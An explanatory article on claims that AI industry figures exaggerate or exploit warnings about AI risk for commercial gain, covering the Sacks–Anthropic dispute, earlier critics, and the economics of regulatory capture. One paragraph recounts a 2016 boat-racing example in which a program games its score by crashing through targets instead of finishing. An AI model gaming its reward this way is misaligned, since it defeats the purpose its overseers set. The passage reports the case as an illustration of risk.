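# Accusations that AI industry figures use warnings about AI risk for commercial gain

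## What is being claimed when someone says AI companies profit from fear?

The heads of several leading AI companies warn that their own technology could cause a catastrophe. Since 2023, critics have replied that these warnings benefit the companies by helping them win favourable laws, attract investors or turn attention away from harm that AI already does. In October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, shared an essay in which he called himself "deeply afraid" of AI's course (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising the White House on AI, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses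 Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

### Four claims in one accusation

Sacks packed a good deal into that sentence. "Strategy" alleges that Anthropic gains from the fear. "Fear-mongering" suggests that Clark inflates the danger, and perhaps that he knows it. "Regulatory capture" alleges that the resulting laws hurt everyone else, and in the same post Sacks blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups. That makes four claims, which people on every side of the dispute tend to run together:

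1. The speaker gains from the warning.
2. The speaker does not believe the warning.
3. The warning is exaggerated or false.
4. The policy that the warning supports harms the public.

The accusation can include four claims: that the speaker gains from the warning, doesn't believe it, exaggerates the danger, and supports a harmful law. Any one of these can be true while the other three are false. A developer might discover that its model can break into banks' software, report this truthfully, sell the banks a defence, and back a testing law that works as intended. The developer gains, but the other three claims are false. A chief executive might back the same law and repeat an equally accurate warning without believing it, out of loyalty to a co-founder, and lose customers as a result. In that case, only the claim of insincerity is true. A professor with no stake in any company might honestly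 put the odds of disaster far too high and ask for a cheap reporting rule that turns out to be useful for catching ordinary faults. The warning is exaggerated, but the professor is sincere, gains nothing and does no harm. Or the professor might have the odds right and campaign, unpaid and sincerely, for a licensing law so badly drafted that it keeps useful medical software off the market and stops nothing dangerous.

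In the real dispute, too, critics can question the companies' motives without denying the danger, and sometimes the same person makes the two claims on separate occasions. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the leading developers to slow down together. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), an approving column in a conservative outlet, reproduced Sacks's long reply. He did not deny the danger. "I don't see what you see in the lab," he wrote, and he said that he would support the companies if their unreleased models frightened them enough to slow down. He attacked the policy and the motive, which he refused to call "purely altruistic". Yet CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reported that in an interview the same month Sacks suggested that fears of AI harming people were overblown: "I think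 this is becoming a panic." One can hold both views, but showing that the companies have a selfish motive does not show that the fears are overblown. The motives Sacks named in his post were also rather respectable. He said the companies feared lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, and that customers wanted reliable models. A firm that slows down because it expects to pay for a real accident is responding to a danger, and its self-interest is no evidence that it made the danger up.

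Other accusers combine the claims differently. The Times Leader's *Apply time-tested wisdom to new challenges from AI* (2026), an editorial from the Las Vegas Review-Journal, grants that AI "undoubtedly poses real and novel concerns" but treats the companies' request for oversight as an old tactic for staying dominant. It alleges gain and bad policy without disputing the truth of the warning. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), by law professor Gregory Dickinson, describes a cycle in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then pass laws that protect established firms and soon go out of date. Dickinson thinks the fear usually goes beyond the facts, though he calls the impulse to legislate "deeply intuitive". He would rather let courts apply the general law of fraud, contract and injury. His argument doesn't depend on anyone lying, so proving that Amodei is sincere would not rebut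 it.

The vaguest accusations are the hardest to test. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* quotes the US vice president's remark that the companies' pleas looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse", which hints at a hidden purpose without naming it. The article then asks whether the rules would burden smaller competitors, and complains that talk of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) distracts from the harm AI already does. This last complaint is harder to classify, because distraction can benefit a company, harm the public, or both, and it can happen even when the warning is true.

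It also matters which warning the accusation is about. Some warnings concern existential risk, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. The Times Leader editorial quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to make AI systems behave as intended and who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. It also quotes Amodei on a nearer-term threat, a swarm of AI agents that takes over the internet and causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Someone could think Hubinger's figure absurd and Amodei's scenario likely. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that people were talking about cybersecurity "because the industry is getting ready to launch some products". He was explaining away talk of hacking, not extinction, and even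 about hacking he alleged only that the industry had something to sell.

The sections below take the four claims separately because each needs different evidence. Revenues, market shares and the likely effects of a rule help show whether a speaker gains. The best evidence of whether the speaker believes the warning is their private statements and any decisions that required a sacrifice. Whether the warning is true depends on what AI systems can do, and judging a policy requires reading the bill.

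### What counts as regulatory capture

Critics who make the charge of bad policy usually call it regulatory capture, a term with a stricter meaning in scholarship than in the debate over AI. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a volume of academic studies, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define it as regulation that an industry, by its own "intent and action", repeatedly directs away from the public interest and toward its own. The definition covers both the text of a law and the way officials apply it. Carpenter and Moss argue that anyone who alleges capture should do three things: state the public interest clearly enough that the statement could be proved wrong; show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest; and show that the industry deliberately sought this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

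Neither a motive nor a benefit meets that standard. Almost any rule leaves somebody better off, and an industry may profit from one by coincidence, because an official made a mistake, or because a rule that serves the public also suits the industry.

Scholars have often been careless in claiming that companies control or benefit from regulation. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law creating a federal railroad commission, because the commission would come to see things the railroads' way. Writers have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only that an interested lawyer predicted it. They are just as wary of a later inference by the economist W. Kip Viscusi about limits on cotton dust in textile mills. Viscusi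 noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes to the limits once they had paid to comply, and inferred that they now valued the rule as an obstacle to newcomers. He may be right, but the rule could also have lasted because American laws are hard to change or because the public liked it.

The same caution applies to a precedent cited in the AI dispute. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column that sides with Sacks, says that the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former US airline regulator, never approved a new major carrier in 40 years. Carpenter and Moss agree that this case probably comes closest to meeting their standard, but even here they find proof of the airlines' intent and action hard to find. In another famous case, historians long blamed established broadcasters for the Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to open more of the spectrum. In *A Focus on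 Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter report that the evidence for this is "essentially zero" and that listeners and radio manufacturers wanted the same decision.

Carpenter and Moss admit that such a high bar may miss some real capture, and that citizens and policymakers will nearly always have to judge on inconclusive evidence. AI raises two further difficulties. First, Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using the statutes Congress has passed to define the public interest, which is little help when people are arguing over whether Congress should pass one. Second, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, count industry influence as capture only when it succeeds and the resulting policy is bad for the public, so persuading lawmakers to adopt a good rule doesn't qualify. A proposal that hasn't been enacted is therefore at most an attempt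 at capture.

An executive can sincerely fear an AI catastrophe and still engage in capture by knowingly shaping the rules to suit the company. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that capture "need not be a corrupt" process, while Carpenter and Moss require that firms *knowingly* push regulation away from the public interest. These positions are compatible if one separates belief in the danger from belief in the remedy. An executive who was honestly wrong about both would have helped make a bad law, which is a different failing.

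People in this dispute also use "capture" for two opposite outcomes. Entry-barrier capture works through strict rules that established firms can bear but newcomers cannot. Weak-rule capture, which Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive", leaves an industry with few or feeble rules. Wei and colleagues note that most people who discuss AI mean only entry-barrier capture, an idea that goes back to a 1971 paper by the economist George Stigler. Moss and Carpenter think weak-rule capture is now probably more common in American regulation generally.

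One of its instruments is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies used preemption to free the banks they supervised from state mortgage laws. In AI, the entry-barrier argument often depends on a compute threshold, which limits a rule to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Laws often use such thresholds to define frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. A threshold exempts every developer below it, so whether it keeps newcomers out depends on where lawmakers set it and how soon a newcomer would have to cross it.

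The difference matters because the two concerns lead to opposite remedies. People who fear entry barriers will want fewer or lighter rules, while people who fear weak rules will want stronger ones. According to the summary of *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026), Timothy Noah, a journalist on the left, rejects the view that AI needs no regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. He and Sacks distrust the same companies but would write very different laws. A single proposal can also draw both charges. In his September post, Sacks objected to evaluators policing smaller competitors, which is a complaint about entry barriers. He also objected to an approval process that would replace liability for harmful products, which is a complaint that the rules would be too lenient on the companies.

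A finding of capture also does not settle what to do next. Moss and Carpenter reason that a regulation with benefits *B* and cost *K* is worth having when *B* − *K* reaches some minimum, *η*. Capture subtracts a further amount, *C*. The public is better off abandoning the regulation or replacing it entirely only when *B* − *K* − *C* falls below *η*. Otherwise, industry influence has made a useful rule less useful, and the sensible response is to repair it.

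### The parties

The most prominent developers asking for rules are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, who wrote *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called in June 2026 for mandatory testing of advanced models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On 30 November both companies again asked for binding limits. VandeHei and Allen (2026) conclude in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that "maybe we should believe them".

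Developers and investors who oppose such rules argue, as Sacks did in response to that latest appeal, that large laboratories can afford the fixed costs but makers of small custom models cannot. Many of these opponents build or finance open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Safety advocates object that people can remove the safeguards from such models, so a small model is not necessarily harmless.

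Chip makers sell to both camps. In a podcast interview, Huang said that executives who ask for regulation have "deeply conflicted" intentions, Slashdot reported. He also said he did not know whether they were aiming for regulatory capture, and he allowed that the pessimists say "a lot of very sensible things", according to PC Gamer. Fortune (2026) reports that he accepts a need for some regulation and safety standards.

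AI ethics critics care more about the harm AI does now and about the power of the companies that build it. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* describes the problem as public bodies coming to serve corporations instead of people, which could mean weak rules as easily as rules that shut out competitors. Safety advocates are researchers and campaigners who press for protection against catastrophic risks, often through non-profit groups. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts them as members of a regulatory capture coalition who supply the moral arguments for rules that others profit from.

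These groups all make the charge against one another. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some corporate accusations of capture, because the accusations seem to serve the accusers' interests. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, had spoken of an "AI safety industrial complex". Hoffman, who called Anthropic "one of the good guys", is a partner in a venture capital firm that has invested in it. Elon Musk, who owns a rival developer, took Sacks's side in the clash. Eleven months later he wrote "Dario is right" in response to Amodei's call for a slowdown.

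## Who has made the accusation, and how has it changed since 2023?

The accusation spread in response to the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy group, published on 30 May 2023. The statement called for the danger of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, and news coverage focused on their names. Within days, commentators asked whether the companies wanted publicity or regulatory capture. Sceptics pointed out that some signatories kept funding the research they warned about, and that a company benefits when the public thinks its software is more powerful than it is.

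This doesn't explain the statement itself very well. David Krueger, then a professor at Cambridge, had proposed the one-sentence format, and the signatories included more than 100 professors of AI, along with specialists in pandemics and nuclear disarmament. The sentence didn't call for any particular law, so nothing in it could favour OpenAI over a newcomer. But executives could still have signed it for private reasons, and people continued to suspect that they had.

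### Investors and advocates of open models

A week after the statement, Marc Andreessen (2023), co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the accusation in a form that many later versions have kept. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, he borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "bootleggers and Baptists", a term for a coalition of moral advocates and profit-seekers who back the same rule. American Baptists supported the prohibition of alcohol because they thought drink was ruining the country, and bootleggers profited because prohibition gave them the alcohol trade. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"). The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel protected from startups and open-source competitors.

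He thought the bootleggers usually win. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Reformers promoted it as a cure for banks that were "too big to fail", but the same banks grew much larger afterward. This is weak evidence by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because the banks' growth does not show that they shaped the law or that the law made them grow.

In the essay, Andreessen writes that anyone who draws a salary or a grant to foster AI panic is "probably a Bootlegger". By that definition, most professional safety researchers would be profiteers. He suggests that people who build AI while warning about it may be motivated by vanity, since confessing to a terrible invention is one way to boast of its importance. He also grants that questioning motives is not enough, and argues separately that the danger is unreal because AI is mathematics and code, is not alive, and will no more develop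 wishes of its own than a toaster will. On a podcast the next month, he described the barrier he expected, saying that an AI business would need "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people" (Fortune, 2023).

Some readers questioned Andreessen's own motives. The newsletter Disconnect mocked the idea that nearly everyone except Andreessen might be deceiving the public, and TIME observed that he was heavily invested in the future he was selling. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar, checked one of the links in Andreessen's essay that supposedly led to people "paid to attack AI". Jacobs wrote in the margin that it led to Stanford researchers who had found many benefits and some causes for concern. Andreessen's firm, a16z, has nevertheless kept to the theory and broadened it. In a later essay, the firm says that advocacy groups often help entrench established companies, and gives this as the reason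 it built its own political programme.

Andrew Ng co-founded the Google Brain research team and once taught OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at Stanford. In October 2023, he told the Australian Financial Review that the biggest technology companies hoped to use the "bad idea that AI could make us go extinct" to bring about strict regulation, Business Insider reported. Andreessen had accepted that some believers were sincere, but Ng accused large companies of spreading a false fear to shut out competition. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) describes the public row that followed. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, which did not fit a theory of corporate conspiracy. His departure counts against Ng's charge, but it doesn't show what motivates the executives who stayed.

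On 29 October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in a post quoted by Futurism that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were "the ones doing massive corporate lobbying". He said that if their campaigns succeeded, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control AI and regulation would wipe out open-source models, an outcome he called a catastrophe. Meta was then one of the largest companies releasing open models, so LeCun was defending his employer's strategy as well as a view about who should control the technology.

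Hassabis answered two days later, on the eve of an international AI summit for which DeepMind was advising the British government. NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim* reports that he denied seeking regulatory capture and divided the risks into present harms such as deepfakes, misuse by "bad actors", and the long-term difficulty of controlling AI that surpasses humans. He wanted the discussion to begin before the dangerous systems arrived. He defended the warning but mostly did not address who would gain. His answer did expose a real disagreement about open release, which deliberately widens access, because he worried about the proliferation of powerful systems and who would have access to them.

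LeCun has repeated the charge since. In late 2025, Anthropic reported a large cyberattack that it said AI had carried out with almost no human oversight, and Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, LeCun replied that companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to frighten people into accepting rules that would disadvantage open models. By then the dispute had moved from the risk of extinction, which nobody can observe in advance, to an incident that outsiders could in principle investigate.

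### Critics who want stronger rules

A different group of critics also attacked the Statement on AI Risk. Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, objected to the attention given to AI that acts on its own, especially when the warnings came from the "same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies". Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, argued in 2023 that the danger lay in the corporations that control AI, and that talk of conscious machines obscured this. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, answered that society could deal with several risks at once, and counted bias, misinformation and cyberattacks among the urgent ones.

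Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have also traced the warnings to an ideology. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements they consider closely related, including transhumanism, which aims to enhance human beings through technology, and effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good. In their account, believers invoke human extinction to justify expensive or harmful projects, while algorithmic bias and environmental damage are neglected. This accusation could be true even if the people giving the warnings believe them. Its weak point is the grouping of the movements. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, said he had never met a "cosmist", although cosmism is one of the seven movements he was supposedly allied with. Other critics objected that some of the movements contradict one another.

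Andreessen worries about entry-barrier capture, whereas Gebru and Torres fear that companies will escape rules on the harm they already do, which is closer to weak-rule capture. The two camps also accuse each other. Andreessen lists "AI ethicist" beside "AI safety expert" among the people he considers "paid to be doomers". Gebru and Torres think that enthusiasts who promise a utopia and pessimists who foresee an apocalypse both use these stories to justify building AI without restraint. Two writers who share their outlook have called a later manifesto by Andreessen a "perfect example" of this ideology.

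In September 2026, Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, revived the distraction argument. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, she complained that people were "once again" discussing existential risk at the expense of dangers that exist today, such as armed forces' use of AI to kill people. She argued that the change of subject is also more comfortable for Silicon Valley.

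Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over its approach to safety and now leads an advocacy organisation, distrusts the companies for almost the opposite reason. He believes the catastrophic risks are real, thinks AI is advancing faster than its makers can control, and alleges that the executives ask for too little. In the same report he said that the companies' talk of safety served to "dissipate and redirect this political will" instead of turning it into something useful. He had advised Jacob Coxon, an engineer who resigned from Anthropic that month and called for a pause.

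One piece of evidence in the report supports him. Conrad Stosz used to head the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency that already tests some models. He noted that the companies were not asking for more oversight from that agency, and said they preferred to set their own auditing terms and choose the evaluators. Stosz now works for one such evaluator, so he knows the arrangement well and has an interest in its outcome. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI replied that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

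### Sacks against Anthropic

David Sacks was criticizing Amodei some months before the quarrel with Jack Clark. In May 2025 he said on *All-In*, a podcast he co-hosts, that Anthropic made headlines with "the most sensationalist version of what could be a legitimate concern". Freedom Bunker, a partisan site friendly to Sacks, has collected his remarks from then on. He called uncontrollable superintelligence and mass unemployment legitimate worries, but said that people were exaggerating them beyond what the evidence supported. He suspected "an agenda" but did not yet say what it was.

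He had an occasion to say so when Clark published an essay on 13 October 2025. The essay, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), began as a talk at a conference in Berkeley. Clark compares humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but when we turn on the light in 2025, he writes, we find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Clark accuses others of spending heavily to persuade the public that AI is only a tool.

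Clark supports the fairy tale with an example from 2016, when he and Amodei both worked at OpenAI and described a program that was learning a boat-racing video game. The program scored more by circling through the same targets, crashing and catching fire, than by finishing the race. Clark thinks a language model trained to satisfy an imperfect measure of helpfulness presents the same problem. The example is also relevant to Andreessen's toaster comparison, because it suggests that an AI system can pursue the wrong goal without being alive. Clark was sure that Anthropic's newest model showed more signs of recognising that it was an AI. He adds that AI tools had begun to write parts of their successors, though he was only guessing about where that would lead.

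Clark's policy advice was modest. He wanted companies to listen to workers, religious leaders and ordinary people. He also wanted the public to force companies to disclose economic data, monitor children's safety and mental health on their platforms, and publish details about systems that behave in unintended ways. Those demands would apply to Anthropic too. His remark that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things" comes closest to Sacks's description of him. It shows that Clark had thought about how public fear leads to legislation, but not that he wanted a law to shut out competitors.

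Sacks made his accusation of "regulatory capture" the next day, but the essay was not his main concern. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports that when Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic, Sacks replied that the real issue was its plan to "backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states like California". He meant Anthropic's support for SB 53, a Californian law that makes large developers publish their safety procedures, and its opposition to a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* describes other friction: Amodei had missed a White House dinner for technology executives, and Anthropic had reportedly refused to let federal law enforcement use its models for domestic surveillance.

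Clark told Bloomberg that the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas and differed slightly in others, according to The Decoder. He compared disclosure about AI to the labels on food and medicine, and said that simple rules now could prevent the kind of restrictive reaction that held back nuclear power. A week after Sacks's post, Amodei published a longer statement. The statement never mentions Sacks, but Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) connects it to the quarrel.

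Most of Amodei's statement concerns loyalty and trade. He lists a $200 million agreement with the Department of War and his praise for the president's AI plan, and points out that the Senate rejected the ban on state laws by 99 votes to 1. He makes two arguments against the charge of capture. The first is that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, an exemption Anthropic supported and had proposed in an early form. The second is that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them "makes no sense for us".

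The first argument is a good answer to the claim that SB 53 would crush small startups. The second is weaker, because Anthropic has very different interests in startups that buy Claude and startups that train rivals to it. The statement also says little about whether Clark's fears were justified, which was half of what Sacks had disputed. 404 Media read it as an attempt to calm investors. Its reporter thought many critics of the industry would agree that the "fear-mongering" was self-serving, but found the charge less persuasive from Sacks and Elon Musk, who had influence over AI policy through the president.

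Sacks left his White House post in March 2026 but remained on the president's council of science advisers. In June, Amodei called for mandatory testing and compared the most powerful future systems to nuclear materials. In July, *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece by the technology adviser Eric Miller, repeated the common objection that small firms could not afford such tests. It also quoted a jibe that Amodei was asking lawmakers to ban his competition. Amodei denied that he wanted open-weight models banned. Capital Brief reports that he wanted mandatory testing for "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed".

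By August, Sacks was attacking a proposal for an AI version of FINRA, the body through which the American securities industry polices its own brokers. Amodei and Hassabis, he said, were behind it. Sacks thought the "self-regulatory" label disguised a government agency that would approve every model before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the motor vehicle offices where Americans queue for their licences, and Freedom Bunker quotes his prediction that it would "become pure regulatory capture" and that China would win. Slow approval and regulatory capture are separate objections, because delays would hurt Anthropic as well as a startup. They would amount to capture only if large companies got through faster or could better withstand the delay.

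### The September 2026 wave

Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September 2026, saying that the industry was "gambling with our lives". His post drew 165 million views, according to Townhall. Four days later Amodei published a call for the leading developers to slow down together. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* reports that Altman and Musk endorsed it. Several of the rival company heads who had signed a general one-sentence statement in 2023 were now asking the industry to slow down.

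President Trump responded on social media the next day, calling efforts to limit the technology a "SICK conspiracy" and saying Amodei was pretending to be a "perfect little angel". On 14 September he phoned Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference and put the call on speakerphone. *I'm telling you, it's a hoax* (Raj, 2026) quotes Trump as telling the audience that the robots would not take over the world and that the alarm suited political opponents and perhaps China. Huang, whose company's shares fell 3.4 per cent that day on fears of a slowdown, agreed that people were panicking. But he called Coxon courageous and said the laboratories could pause voluntarily if they felt out of control.

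"Hoax" is a stronger word than Sacks had used, since it denies that there is any danger. That denial seems inconsistent with the administration's conduct. In June the Commerce Department had cut off foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's most capable models, citing national security. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it shut both models down for everyone. In the same post that mocked Amodei, Trump boasted that his administration had stopped AI companies from doing dangerous things.

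China's government objected to a different part of Amodei's essay, in which he asked for continued limits on sales of advanced chips to China and warned that a Chinese lead in AI would put the world in grave danger. Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). Within two days, the American president had suggested that China might be behind the alarm, and the state-run Global Times had called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for containing China. These complaints are compatible only because Amodei had asked for both a slower pace, which might help Chinese developers catch up, and chip controls, which would hold them back.

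In the post in which he told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down, Sacks proposed a test. If they did so without waiting for a law, they would earn goodwill, and if they did not, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", as Townhall quotes him. On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay, with proposals for legislation, and disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safety and security. The delay was short, but it was the kind of step Sacks had asked for. It earned no goodwill from Sacks, who wrote that the capture "could not be more obvious" and contrasted Amodei's "high-minded words" with the "mercenary deeds" of his lobbyists. That moved the argument from what Amodei says to what his staff ask for in private, a question that documents could partly settle.

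### How the accusation has changed

In 2023 the accusers targeted a handful of chief executives and, in Andreessen's case, the experts who gave them moral support. By October 2025, Sacks was blaming one company. The accusations have since widened again. Townhall's September column added Coxon, the donors behind groups that publicised his resignation, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and that Amodei had suggested as an outside inspector. On 1 December, Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a conservative commentary, added Amodei's wife and a roommate, and alleged that Anthropic and its associates control the institutions that would carry out his proposals. A theory this broad is hard to refute, because any expert who supports Amodei can be added to it.

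Accounts of what the companies allegedly stand to gain have also changed. Andreessen and LeCun spoke of a cartel protected from open-source competition. Sacks added state laws and political bias to the list, then an approval agency, and by September 2026 he was accusing the companies of wanting relief from antitrust law and product liability. As large share offerings approached, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the companies' calls for caution seemed meant to please investors. He said that presenting themselves as the safest bet would also help them keep out smaller competitors.

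Since the Democrats won the midterm elections of November 2026, Sacks has worried at least as much about the government. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) reports his forecast that a federal AI department would demand changes to models before release, creating a censorship regime "turbocharged by superintelligence". This forecast is itself a warning about catastrophic misuse of AI, made in support of a policy, and he would presumably want people to judge it on its merits.

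The accusers are also much closer to power than they were in 2023. When LeCun complained of corporate lobbying that year, the accused executives had a more receptive audience. DeepMind was advising the British government, and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had publicly welcomed the Statement on AI Risk. Two years later the leading accuser worked in the White House, and by September 2026 the president was making a version of the accusation himself. The accusers' influence in Congress is less secure. Democrats, who take control in January, plan bills on independent testing and liability. Even before the election, the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill that would let the government block the release of models it considers unsafe, with a right of appeal to the federal courts.

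## How could AI companies profit from regulation or from an agreed slowdown?

Economists had explained why some companies ask for regulation, despite the cost of complying, long before anyone accused Anthropic of doing so. Their explanations hold only under certain conditions, but people who apply them to the AI dispute tend to leave those conditions out.

### Why an industry might want rules

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, gave the classic account in his 1971 article *The Theory of Economic Regulation*. Governments can do things for an industry that it cannot do for itself, such as paying subsidies, keeping out newcomers, holding back substitute products and fixing prices. Stigler argued that industries therefore seek regulation and usually get it on terms that suit them. The public tolerates this because the losses are spread so thinly. Suppose a rule moves $100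 million a year from 100 million customers to five firms. Each firm gains $20 million, which can pay for extensive lobbying, while each customer loses $1, too little to make opposing the rule worthwhile.

Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. States with many farm-owned trucks tended to allow heavier loads, while states where the railways relied on short hauls, which trucks could most easily take over, tended to set lower limits.

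He also thought that regulation had drawbacks for the industry that sought it, because small firms have more influence in politics than their market share would give them, official procedures are slow and expensive, and outsiders get a say in the industry's affairs. This fits AI fairly well. Chip makers, advocacy groups and startup investors all lobby over the same bills, so a developer that asks Congress for regulation cannot control who else tries to shape it.

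Voters might still object if a politician openly did an industry a favour. Andreessen borrowed Yandle's idea of a coalition that avoids this problem. Yandle's own example, in his 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*, was a law that closes liquor shops on Sundays. The Baptists argue for the law in public on moral grounds, so the bootleggers who benefit from it can keep quiet.

Safety campaigners and established AI companies care about different parts of a law. A campaigner who wants developers to test their models may not mind whether testing costs every company the same amount or an amount proportional to its size. An established company cares a great deal, because a flat cost hurts its small rivals most. If some companies do support AI regulation for commercial gain, their influence should show in the details of the bills.

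Also in 1983, Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* how a firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs. A firm that cuts its prices to ruin a competitor loses money at once and can only hope to earn it back later. Raising a competitor's costs can be profitable immediately, even if the competitor stays in business and only sells less or charges more.

A firm that sells *q* units at price *P*, with an average cost of *c*, makes a profit of (*P* − *c*)*q*. Suppose a new rule raises the firm's average cost by Δ*c*, but hurts its rivals enough that the firm can raise its price by Δ*P* and still sell *q* units. Its profit changes by (Δ*P* − Δ*c*)*q*, so it gains if its price rises by more than its average cost. That can happen only if the rivals were holding the price down before the rule.

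The R Street Institute applies all three ideas to AI. It describes a market in which five or six companies have taken turns in the lead and about ten more follow closely. Prices for models of a given quality have fallen by roughly 80% since 2023. It argues that companies under that much pressure may seek government protection. They also know more about their models than lawmakers do, and could use that advantage to influence how a law defines the developers it covers.

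R Street shows that established firms have an incentive to seek such rules, but it gives no case of an AI company that obtained one and profited. Compliance costs also may not stop the rivals that hold prices down. Alongside Anthropic and OpenAI, R Street lists Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon among the market leaders, and none of these would struggle to pay for a safety test. Its example of a surprising newcomer is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, which an American law would affect only if it covered models used in the United States as well as those trained there.

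In an exchange on X, Amodei complained of a "Silicon Valley shorthand" that equates regulation with capture and capture with concentrated power. He wrote that many people elsewhere see regulation as restraining corporations, though he did not fully endorse that view either. Under Salop and Scheffman's arithmetic, either view could be right, depending on the rule.

### When the gain exceeds the cost

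A rule can raise an AI developer's profit by deterring or weakening its rivals. The developer's main losses are its own cost of complying and any profit it forgoes if the rule delays its products. It gains only if the extra profit is greater than these two losses combined.

A rule that raises every AI company's costs can still increase a large developer's profit if it drives smaller competitors out of business. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule costs every firm $5 million a year in testing, paperwork and lawyers. That is 0.05% of revenue for a large developer with $10 billion a year, but 25% for a startup with $20 million, which may be enough to close it. If twenty such startups close, and the large developer takes half of their combined $400 million in revenue and keeps half of that as profit, it gains $100 million. After paying $5 million to comply, it is $95 million better off.

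If lawmakers exempt the startups, they stay in business. The large developer gains nothing from the rule and still pays its $5 million.

Now suppose the rule does cover the startups, but the required tests also delay the large developer's next model by six weeks. If the model would have earned $1 billion in profit over a year, the delay costs the developer about $115 million. Overall, the developer is $20 million worse off, even though the rule has eliminated twenty small competitors.

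| Invented case | Gain from lost rivals | Cost of complying | Cost of delay | Result for the large developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule covers everyone | $100m | $5m | none | $95m gain |
| Startups exempt | none | $5m | none | $5m loss |
| Rule covers everyone, six-week delay | $100m | $5m | $115m | $20m loss |
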